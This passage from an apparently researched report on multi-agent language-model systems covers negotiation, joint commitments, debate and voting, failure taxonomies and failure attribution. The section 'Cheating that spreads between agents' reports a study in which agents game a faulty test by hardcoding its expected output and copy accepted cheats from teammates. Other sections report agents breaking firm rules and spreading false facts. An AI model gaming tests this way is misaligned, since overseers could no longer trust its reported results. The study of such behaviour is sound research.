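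The lie no longer helps A if the agents can agree on a weighted coin toss to decide who does all the declared work. If A hides one letter, the fair weights give him a 3/8 chance of walking the whole 8-unit loop. Otherwise, he still has to make his 2-unit secret trip. His average distance is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units, so he saves only 3.75 units, less than if he had been honest.

In *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993) proved that an agent negotiating over all-or-nothing deals can't benefit from any lie in a concave domain, where the extra work a task requires never increases as an agent takes on more tasks. In the wider class of subadditive domains, where doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately, agents can often gain by declaring decoy tasks.

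These results cover lies about what an agent has to do, but not broken promises, because the 1989 paper assumes each agent can verify whether the other has kept its side of the deal. That is a strong assumption when the other agent is another company's black box.

A chatbot may have instructions to "get a good price" but no numerical value for each deal, and the proofs don't apply to an agent that might concede because the other side wrote politely. To get the guarantees, an orchestrator could have ordinary code calculate the values and apply Zeuthen's rule, and use the language model only to read and write the messages.

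Bargaining in pairs can also miss good deals. Endriss imagines three agents in a circle. Each holds its second-favourite item, the agent on its left holds its favourite, and the agent on its right holds the item it likes least. No two agents can make a swap that both would accept, but if everyone takes the item from the left, all three get their favourite. An orchestrator in touch with all three could propose this. However, with three or more agents, what counts as a concession is no longer obvious. Endriss compares seven definitions. Under the weakest, which only requires a new offer to be better for at least one other agent, the negotiation may never end.

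### Promising to tell the others

After agents have divided up the work, each relies on the others to do their part. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate through signs and rules but have no common goal, with drivers in a convoy, who have decided to travel together.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, asked what a convoy needs beyond two drivers who each intend to do their part. Suppose A is leading B home. If A realises he doesn't remember the way, he may drop the goal as impossible, and nothing in his own intention then stops him from driving off without B. Even if A never gives up, an unexpected turn might lead B to conclude that he has.

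Their solution is a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if:

- Both believe that they haven't achieved it yet.
- Both want to achieve it.
- Until both believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, each either keeps working towards it or, having found out that it is achieved or impossible, works to let the other know.

Each of these beliefs must also be mutual, which means that A believes it, B believes it, A believes that B believes it, and so on.

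Under the third condition, an agent that discovers the goal is impossible may stop working on it, but must then adopt the goal of telling its partner. This lets each agent keep working without constantly checking on the other, because the other would report if the work had become pointless.

The theory assumes that messages between agents always arrive. *Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) cites an earlier proof that mutual belief is unattainable when messages may fail to arrive, so real systems can only approximate it.

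Jennings also separates two things that the definition combines. A commitment is a pledge to do something, and a convention is a rule for when to reconsider the pledge and whom to tell. One of his sample conventions is for networks with limited capacity:

1. If the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted, drop the commitment.
2. If it is achieved, tell every agent whose work is related to it.
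3. If it is dropped for another reason, tell every agent whose work can't succeed without it.
4. Tell agents that would merely have found the result useful only if the network isn't overloaded.

In the traveller's case, the insurance question can't be settled without the length of the connection. If the airline's bot can't find the booking, the third rule requires it to report this at once, so the orchestrator can ask her for the time instead. The search for later flights doesn't depend on the insurance, so it can continue even if the insurer's bot fails.

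A convention also determines how often an agent should reconsider its plans. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered, did better than "cautious" ones, which reconsidered readily. More sophisticated conventions became more useful when the environment changed quickly. An orchestrator that reviews its whole plan after every reply may therefore waste effort on a short, stable task.

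*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes coordination failures among simulated helicopter pilots built for military training. The pilots had specific coordination rules for each situation but no general duty to report to one another. In one exercise, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it. Adding a rule for each failure didn't solve the problem, because new failures kept appearing. Tambe replaced the specific rules with about 300 general ones, based mainly on joint commitments. Under these rules, pilots also weigh the drawbacks of sending a message against the risk of staying silent.

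An orchestrator has the same problem when a specialist gives up silently. It can't distinguish a slow agent from one that has stopped, so it waits until a time limit expires. It could have used that time to ask another agent or tell the user. Any question that depends on the missing result has to wait too. If the orchestrator goes ahead without the result, it may answer the traveller's question about her flight without mentioning that no agent checked her insurance.

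An error report such as "I couldn't find this policy number" is much more useful than silence, because the orchestrator can learn from it both that the request failed and what to fix. A developer can ask for such reports in a specialist's instructions. With another company's bot, the orchestrator has to set its own time limit and treat silence as a failure.

### Debate between language models

Agents that have all attempted the same question can also try to settle it by discussion. Du and colleagues popularised this for language models in 2023. In the usual procedure, which Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set out formally, the agents work as follows:

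1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the others' answers and writes a new one.
3. They repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer wins.

Debate is meant to help agents notice each other's mistakes. But the procedure ends in a vote, and a vote among several agents often beats a single agent even without discussion. To separate the two effects, Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. They used five copies of a small model and seven tests, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, completing a passage and judging which of two replies people prefer.

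| Average accuracy over seven tests | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each agent reads only some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

In experiments by Choi and colleagues, voting without debate beat every form of debate on average, and longer debates mostly did worse than shorter ones. Nine of the 18 combinations of model, debate format and length scored below a single agent, so the averages don't support their claim that debate consistently outperforms a single agent.

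The format closest to an orchestrator has a central agent that collects the others' answers in each round and writes the updated answer. This format did worst with both models. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 43% this way after two rounds, compared with 81% alone and 99% with a vote. A small model seems to be a poor choice for the central role, though a stronger one might do better.

Debate did help on some tests. On the medical questions, Qwen scored 80.5% to 81.6% across the debate formats, compared with 79.4% with a vote. In the medical study by Ji and colleagues, a committee whose members read each other's work similarly gained about one point over voting.

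### Why discussion might add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of debate. An agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads the other agents' answers, it adds 1 to each answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that it is right 60% of the time. In the first round, an average of three agents give the right answer and two give the wrong one. An agent that adds all five answers, including its own, to its starting weights ends up with average weights of 6 and 4, which is still 60%. The agents may move towards or away from the right answer in a particular debate, but their average chance of being right does not change. Mathematicians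 call such a process a martingale.

Voting after a debate can be less accurate than voting before it, because debate can remove the independence that makes voting useful. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 68% of the time. If they debate until all five agree, and their average accuracy is still 60%, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

However, the model assumes much of its conclusion, because its agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If a correct argument is more persuasive than a wrong one, the average belief should move towards the truth. Choi and colleagues accept this, and they improved debate by giving correct answers more influence. To do this, an orchestrator would first need some sign of which answers are correct, such as a calculation it can check or a quotation from a document.

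Language models often don't find the correct argument more persuasive than a wrong one. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) examines how often agents abandon a correct answer for a wrong one after reading the others' replies. In one experiment, each agent was told to maximise its total payoff, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This didn't significantly reduce the switches from right to wrong, regardless of how many other agents agreed with the one that switched, and in many cases it increased them.

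That result is also a reason for caution about the penalties and auctions described above, because describing a payoff in a prompt is not the same as giving an agent an incentive. A penalty for overconfidence can work on a chatbot's owner, who pays it and can retrain the bot, or on a model during training, but it may have no useful effect on a model that only reads about it.

A single agent with false information can mislead the others too. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes debates between three copies of GLM-4.7-Flash on 114 questions from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Some agents received either a false claim or a true, relevant passage before the debate.

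| What the agents received | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 87.7% |
| A true passage, one agent | 84.2% |
| A true passage, all three | 87.7% |
| A false fact, one agent | 71.9% |
| A false fact, all three | 55.3% |

Misinforming one of the three agents lowered accuracy by about 16 points, nearly half the drop from misinforming all three. The true passages didn't help, but they hardly helped an agent working alone either, so the agents probably didn't need them. The experiment shows that a false fact can spread through a debate, but not that useful facts spread less well.

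In most of these experiments, the agents are copies of one model with the same information, whereas the traveller's bots have different information. The airline's bot can tell the insurer's bot that the connection is 50 minutes, which the insurer's bot could not have found itself. The argument that discussion adds nothing on average doesn't apply when bots share such evidence rather than only their verdicts.

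When several agents can answer the same question, the orchestrator should probably collect their answers independently and keep them. If the answers agree, a debate adds little. If they disagree, the orchestrator can ask each agent for the evidence behind its answer, such as the booking record or the policy clause, and let an agent change its answer only when it can cite new evidence. Without that rule, a later consensus may only reflect which answer the agents saw most often.

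## How coordination fails and how to detect it

An orchestrator can give a wrong answer even when every agent it consulted was right. Suppose the airline's bot correctly reports the 50-minute connection and the insurer's bot correctly reports the 90-minute condition, but the orchestrator writes: "Your connection is 50 minutes, which is tight, but your policy covers you if you miss the second flight." The orchestrator has left out the 90-minute condition, so the traveller boards her first flight believing she is insured.

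The same wrong answer could have had other causes. The insurer's bot might have left the condition out of its reply, so the orchestrator never received it. The airline's bot might have misread the connection as 95 minutes, and the insurer's bot might have used that number. Or the insurer's bot might have objected that 50 is less than 90, but the orchestrator kept the answer it had already drafted. These failures need different fixes, but the traveller gets much the same confident sentence each time.

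The developer may not notice a failure either. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finished without any error signal. To find such failures, the developer has to follow a piece of information from one agent to the next.

### Conditions that disappear on the way

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses unique labels to track whether information passes between agents. The benchmark has 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (the work of deploying and running software), each for a team of two to six agents. In 232 of the tasks, one agent starts with a requirement that carries a label, such as DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS. A program then searches the other agents' outputs for that label.

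The score is the depth the label reached divided by the depth of the team. A chain of four agents has three steps, so a label that gets from the first agent to the third scores two thirds.

The benchmark covers five layouts. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a branching tree, agents pass work to several others, and in a merging layout, several agents send their work to one that combines it. In a fully connected team, every agent reads every other agent's messages. The fifth category is other networks with loops.

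| Layout | GPT 4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen-3.5-35B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 75.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% | 48.3% |
| Branching tree | 77.4% | 76.1% | 91.1% | 49.3% |
| Merging | 49.4% | 64.4% | 81.7% | 20.7% |
| Other networks with loops | 96.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two layouts score well because most agents receive the label directly and no agent has to pass it on. The traveller's orchestrator can't rely on this, because it has to merge two replies however the messages are routed.

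Mazumder and colleagues also checked how often the label was lost in a single step, when one agent's output contained it but the next agent's did not. With GPT 4.1 mini, this happened in 16% of the steps in chains and 33% of the steps in merging layouts. The loss rate in merging layouts ranged from 1.6 times the rate in chains with Llama to 5 times with Qwen. The Qwen figure is based on very few losses, about ten in 64 steps in merging layouts and three in 96 steps in chains.

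They then traced all 90 failures in merging layouts. In 47, the failure was synthesis loss, meaning that the label was in at least one reply that reached the merging agent but not in the merged answer. In 22, the label never reached the merging agent. Almost all of these happened at the start, because the first agent didn't mention its requirement in any message. In the other 21, the merged answer contained the label but a later agent dropped it.

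In a case of synthesis loss much like the traveller's, an agent told the merging agent that all software had to come from an approved private registry, and labelled this a "Critical Security Constraint". The merging agent wrote an otherwise complete deployment plan, with the number of copies to run, the update procedure and the resource limits, but left out the restriction. Someone who read only the plan would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

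A missing label doesn't prove that the requirement was lost, because an agent could keep the requirement and drop only its odd label. To check, Mazumder and colleagues searched the 47 merged answers for the separate words of each label and found none. This search could still miss a reworded requirement. For example, "keep the raw data for 97 days" shares no whole word with "RTN97DAYS". In the two cases they describe in detail, though, the requirement itself was gone.

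The comparison between layouts has limits too. Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for a particular layout, so the merging tasks may be harder in ways that balancing by subject and difficulty doesn't remove. With GPT 4.1 mini, the gap between merging layouts and chains narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Mazumder and colleagues attribute the poor results of merging to competition between the merging agent's inputs, but the average number of inputs barely correlated with whether a label survived. Still, merging did worst with all four models. These were small or cheap models, and stronger ones might well lose less.

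### False beliefs and private details

The same benchmark measures how far unwanted information spreads. In 226 tasks, one agent receives a false statement, such as the wrong network port for a service. A judge model counts the responses that treat the statement as true. A response counts even if it only relies on the statement without repeating it, for example by planning firewall rules around the wrong port.

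On average, falsehoods spread to 17.7% of responses with GPT 4.1 mini, 20.7% with Qwen, 22.0% with Gemini and 40.3% with Llama. In a separate test with Llama, the rate rose from 40% for the least plausible falsehoods to 81% for the most plausible.

With every model, false statements spread least in the merging layouts, which were also the most likely to lose labels. GPT 4.1 mini adopted false statements in 7% of responses in those layouts, compared with 23% in fully connected teams. The differences between layouts were statistically significant only for Llama, but the pattern is what we would expect if merging agents drop true and false statements alike. Letting every agent read everything would protect the 90-minute condition, but it might also give a misread connection time more chances to spread.

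In another 230 tasks, teammates invite an agent to break a firm rule it has been given. The agent gave in on 0.9% of its turns with Qwen and 10.1% with Llama.

Private details can also leak from one task into the next. To measure this, Mazumder and colleagues put private strings into a first task, ran a second task in the same session and searched its output for the strings. On average, between 2.6% (GPT 4.1 mini) and 4.9% (Llama) of the strings reappeared, but the differences between models were not significant. The true leakage may be higher, because the search finds only exact copies.

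In a travel assistant, such a leak could put one customer's booking reference in the next customer's answer. The obvious precaution is to start every specialist with an empty memory for each customer. An orchestrator can do this for its own agents, but it can't confirm that another company's black-box agent has cleared its memory.

### Mistakes that agents notice but don't correct

A mistake that has spread does no harm if another agent catches it in time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined how often agents in debates fail to do this. The study covered 7,300 debates on eight sets of questions, on subjects such as finance, medicine, ethics and programming. The agents used open models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

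The final answer was wrong in 3,543 debates, and 3,211 of these lasted more than one round. Language models sorted the problems in these 3,211 debates into six broad categories, which can overlap. On a sample of 200, the models' labels closely matched those of human annotators.

Failed correction appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. This category includes ignoring a correction, drifting away from a right answer and sticking to a wrong reading of the question. Consensus problems, such as agreeing before anyone had checked the evidence, appeared in 83.4%.

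The first figure is less surprising than it looks, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct an error. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful, though it leaves out the programming questions.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Failed correction | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
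| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one mistake. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, so the two groups seem to differ mainly in whether the agents recovered. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the model that labelled the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates was not given the outcome.

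Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first read each other's answers. If the majority was wrong at the start, it stayed wrong about two thirds of the time. A correct minority changed the final answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%. On the ethics questions, it changed the answer in 1.9% of debates and failed to in 28.8%.

Pitre and colleagues also compared debates that used the same questions and differed in only one design choice. Giving agents access to retrieved documents had the largest effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a correct minority.

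Adding a supervisor stopped some groups from switching back and forth between answers, but it didn't reduce failures overall. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. An orchestrator supervising a debate may therefore make it more orderly without making its answers more accurate.

### Two ways to classify failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier and broader classification. It sorts fourteen failure modes into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed the list by closely reading 150 records of multi-agent runs, then published more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks.

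The fourteen modes include repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early. They cover a whole run, from the instructions to the final check. The debate categories describe in much more detail how a group reaches agreement, but they barely cover systems in which agents have different jobs. The missing 90-minute condition would probably count as ignored input on the older list, but it fits less well into the debate categories because agents in a debate all answer the same question.

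Neither list was designed for agents that belong to different companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a list for agents with private data and compares it with the fourteen modes. Three of the fourteen, including loss of the conversation history, can only happen in a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Some new modes appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs. "Delegation without integration", in which an agent delegates work but doesn't use the result, occurs in both kinds of system.

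### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong value the test expected.

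The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, where an automatic label marked programs that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

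Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. An orchestrator's instructions may well contain a similar sentence about when a request counts as finished.

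An accepted cheat might spread because agents treat the label as permission, or because the code shows them a method that passes. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The drop shows that the label matters, but most agents still copied a cheat that the record described as penalised, which supports the second explanation too.

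Even a good reviewer didn't stop agents from copying cheats. In one experiment, a second language model reviewed each program and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the other agents could still read the cheats in the record, almost all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. After three more rounds, 30% of the others were cheating on the first problem. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

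The habit lasted within a conversation but mostly didn't carry over to a new one. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

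The effect also depends heavily on the model. With one accepted cheat in view, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% otherwise. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

All the tasks were programming problems that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Customer-service agents could have a similar incentive if the system marked a request as resolved whenever the customer got a plain yes or no. A bot that left out awkward conditions would look successful in a shared record, but it is unknown whether other bots would copy it.

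### Finding the agent that caused a failure

After finding a wrong answer, a developer has to work out which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause as the "decisive error", the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would turn the failed run into a successful one, assuming that the agents then act correctly on the change.

The traveller's case shows why that can be hard to apply:

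1. The orchestrator asks both bots at once, without telling the insurer's bot how long the connection is.
2. The airline's bot replies with 50 minutes.
3. The insurer's bot replies with the 90-minute rule.
4. The orchestrator writes an answer that omits the rule.

Correcting step 4 would give the traveller the right answer. So would correcting step 1, because with the connection time, the insurer's bot could have replied that the policy doesn't pay. The definition therefore gives step 1 if asking both bots at once counts as a mistake, and step 4 if it doesn't. People could easily disagree about the step while agreeing that the orchestrator was at fault.

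Zhang and colleagues had three experts identify the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One. This took more than 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. GPT-4o was then tested on finding the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over both types of system, and over runs where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

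| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole record helped to identify the agent at fault, but it was less accurate than guessing for identifying the step. On Magentic-One's longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the right step almost 0% of the time. The methods were more useful when their verdicts were added up. Over all the Magentic-One failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause, even though many individual verdicts were wrong. A developer could use these totals to decide which agent to work on first.

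Newer methods have much higher reported accuracy. *ASCon* (2026), a model built for this purpose, identifies the right agent 81.6% of the time and the right step 63.9% of the time. It was tested on different data from Zhang and colleagues' study, so these figures don't measure progress since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does use their data, and it found that every method it compared was still markedly worse at finding steps than at finding agents. The difficulty seems to come from having several agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 multi-agent records from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Zhang and colleagues' dataset, and leaves out the single-agent records because existing methods already get nearly all of them right.

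High scores can also come from flaws in the test. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a program can guess the labelled step from its position. If most mistakes in a dataset come early, a program that always names an early step will score well without reading anything. The paper therefore reports only the improvement over a position-based guess. *BLADE* (2026) removes hidden data left over from building the test, which would otherwise reveal where somebody inserted an error.

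No method can be expected to match the labels perfectly, because people don't fully agree on them. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators looked for the earliest point in each record where a repair could start. All three chose the same point 73.9% of the time, and at least two agreed 95.9% of the time. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some records in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

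The developer of an orchestrator that uses black-box agents usually needs to know only which agent caused a failure. If it was the insurer's bot, the developer can report the problem or choose another bot but can't correct a step inside it. The specific step matters when the orchestrator itself caused the failure, and the developer has the full record of the orchestrator's steps.

### Catching the missing condition

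To measure synthesis loss in their own system, developers can adapt the method with planted strings. They can't put a string inside the insurer's bot, but they can replace the bot with a stand-in during testing:

1. The stand-in always returns the same reply, which contains the 90-minute condition and a unique code.
2. The developer sends the orchestrator a hundred differently worded questions about missed connections.
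3. A program searches each of the orchestrator's messages and final answers for the code.
4. A person or a judge model reads the answers without the code, in case the orchestrator kept the condition and dropped only the code.

The results show how often the condition disappears and at which step. They apply only to the model and instructions tested, so the developer should repeat the test after changing either.

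Tracing each sentence of the answer to a source doesn't reveal omissions, but the developer can run that check in the other direction and start from the replies:

kept = conditions that the answer states or applies ÷ conditions in the agents' replies

The wrong answer to the traveller scores 0 out of 1, and an answer that the policy won't pay, because it requires 90 minutes, scores 1. A language model would have to find the conditions first, and it could miss some.

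The orchestrator could also try to prevent the loss by copying every condition from the replies into a separate list before merging, then including that list in the merging prompt alongside the replies. Mazumder and colleagues propose something similar, repeating the constraints during merging, but leave testing it to future work. The list should help if the merging model overlooks conditions. It would help less if the model reads them but treats them as unimportant, as AggAgent often did with evidence it had already retrieved.

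### Which other repairs have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for access to documents, which roughly halved the failure rate in Pitre and colleagues' comparison. With this access, the insurer's bot would look up the policy clause for every question instead of answering from memory. The orchestrator would still have to keep the clause's conditions when it merged the replies.

The evidence for keeping minority answers is weaker. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Saving every agent's first answer would guard against this. Pitre and colleagues recommend verifying minority answers but didn't test whether doing so helps. In the medical experiment by Ji and colleagues, a judge that saw the evidence but not how many agents supported each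 answer was no more accurate than the open committee.

Pitre and colleagues tested a program that predicts, after each round, whether a particular problem will begin in the next. It uses only the changes in the agents' answers and stated confidence. It caught 69% of the debates in which agents agreed too early, and 60% of its warnings about this were right. For disagreements that the agents never resolved, its accuracy was 58%, compared with 55% for a program that never gives a warning. These results are more modest than Pitre and colleagues suggest when they describe the program's ability to catch problems as very high.

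The program did better on cases where an agent had answered "unknown" and the group then failed to recover. It caught 74% of these cases, and 88% of its warnings were right. A simpler rule, which warns whenever an agent says it doesn't know, caught 92% of them, and 74% of its warnings were right. An orchestrator could easily use that rule to send the question to another agent. These tests measured only the predictions, so it is unclear how many failures an orchestrator would prevent by acting on them.

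A final check can approve mistakes instead of catching them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the fourteen failure modes to its own agents' records and found that incorrect verification separated failures from successes better than any other mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents had wrongly approved an output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. A model checking whether its own answer looks complete may just approve it, so a definite test, such as comparing 50 with 90 in ordinary code, is safer where one exists.

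Vaid's experiments show that the timing and placement of a warning also matter. In one experiment, each agent saw the work of six teammates, one of them a cheater, without acceptance labels. When nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 when one honest teammate had posted a warning about the faulty test in the team chat, and to 2 when there were two warnings. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the record, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference. Of 84 agents, 78 still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

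Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. For the traveller's orchestrator, this would mean having the insurer's bot check the draft before anyone treats it as finished. That takes another call, but the bot has the policy and could flag the missing 90-minute condition. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also stop agents from copying it, but Vaid leaves testing this to future research.

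## Whether the layer beats a single agent at equal cost

An orchestrator uses extra model calls to plan, consult several agents, merge their replies and check the result. A single agent could use those calls too, for example by answering the question several times and choosing the most common answer. To find out whether an orchestrator is worth having, a developer therefore needs to compare it with a single agent that has the same tools, information and budget.

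### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a single agent answers 60% of questions correctly at a cost of 1 per question, and an orchestrated system answers 66% correctly at a cost of 4. Over 100 questions, the single agent costs 100 and gets 60 right, or 1.67 per correct answer. The orchestrated system costs 400 and gets 66 right, or 6.06 per correct answer. Its six additional correct answers cost an extra 300, or 50 each. That might be worth paying for questions about insurance claims, but probably not for questions about gate numbers.

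The developer could also spend more on the single agent by running it three times and taking a majority vote. If each question has two possible answers and the agent's mistakes are independent, the vote is right 64.8% of the time at a cost of 3. The orchestrator then leads by only 1.2 points, and each additional correct answer over the vote costs about 83. Real attempts by one model share many mistakes, so the vote might gain much less, and the developer has to run it to find out how much.

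Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources to record for both systems: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, delay, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No comparison can equalise all six, so researchers should choose which ones to match before they see the results. Three outcomes are then possible:

- The orchestrated system beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resources. This counts as a gain over that baseline.
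- A baseline that used no more does as well or better. This rules out a gain.
- Neither has happened, so the question stays open.

In the invented case, beating a single attempt leaves the question open, because that attempt cost only a quarter as much.

Matching the number of calls doesn't match the number of tokens, because agents also use tokens to read each other's answers. If K agents answer in T rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the whole run uses as many tokens as k independent attempts, where

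k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

and r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 6 + 3 = 9. A fair vote would therefore use nine attempts, although the agents made only six calls.

The choice of single agent for comparison matters as much as the budget. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) compared ways of choosing among six small models. A random choice was right 59.4% of the time, the best single model 68.3%, and a vote of all six 67.9%. The paper's own matcher, which sends each question to one model, scored 70.2%, 12.5 points below the oracle ceiling of 82.7%. The matcher beat a random choice by 10.8 points but the best single model by only 1.9.

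### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

In one of the broadest comparisons so far, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations. They ran nine models on four sets of tasks, and eight of those models on two more, in each of five arrangements:

- One agent works alone.
- Several agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
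- An orchestrator directs several agents, checks their work and combines it.
- Several agents debate as equals.
- An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

All five arrangements had the same tools and task prompts. The table gives the change relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Change with separate agents | Change with an orchestrator |
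|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

These percentages make the gain look larger than the losses. With an orchestrator, the financial analysis score rose by 28 points, from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the Minecraft score fell by 29 points, from 56.8% to 28.2%. The relative change averaged −0.3% across all tasks and multi-agent arrangements.

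Records of individual runs suggest that these two tasks came out so differently because only the financial one had useful work for several agents to do at once. For a financial question, one agent could read news about regulation while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do this in sequence and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the ingredients and crafted the item. The orchestrator gave one agent the recipe, had another check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and left the only necessary step to a third.

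Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict a configuration's score. According to the equation, adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent gets more than about 45% right. This makes sense because a good single agent leaves fewer mistakes to fix, while coordinating the agents takes just as much effort.

The 45% threshold is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper calls it the most robust finding, but the part of the equation that produces it did not pass the stricter statistical tests. The part that passed shows only that configurations tend to score well on tasks where a single agent scores well. The table also includes exceptions to the threshold. An orchestrator made results worse on the command-line tasks, even though single agents scored only 34.4% there, and debate improved results by 5.6% on the workplace tasks, where single agents scored 62.9%.

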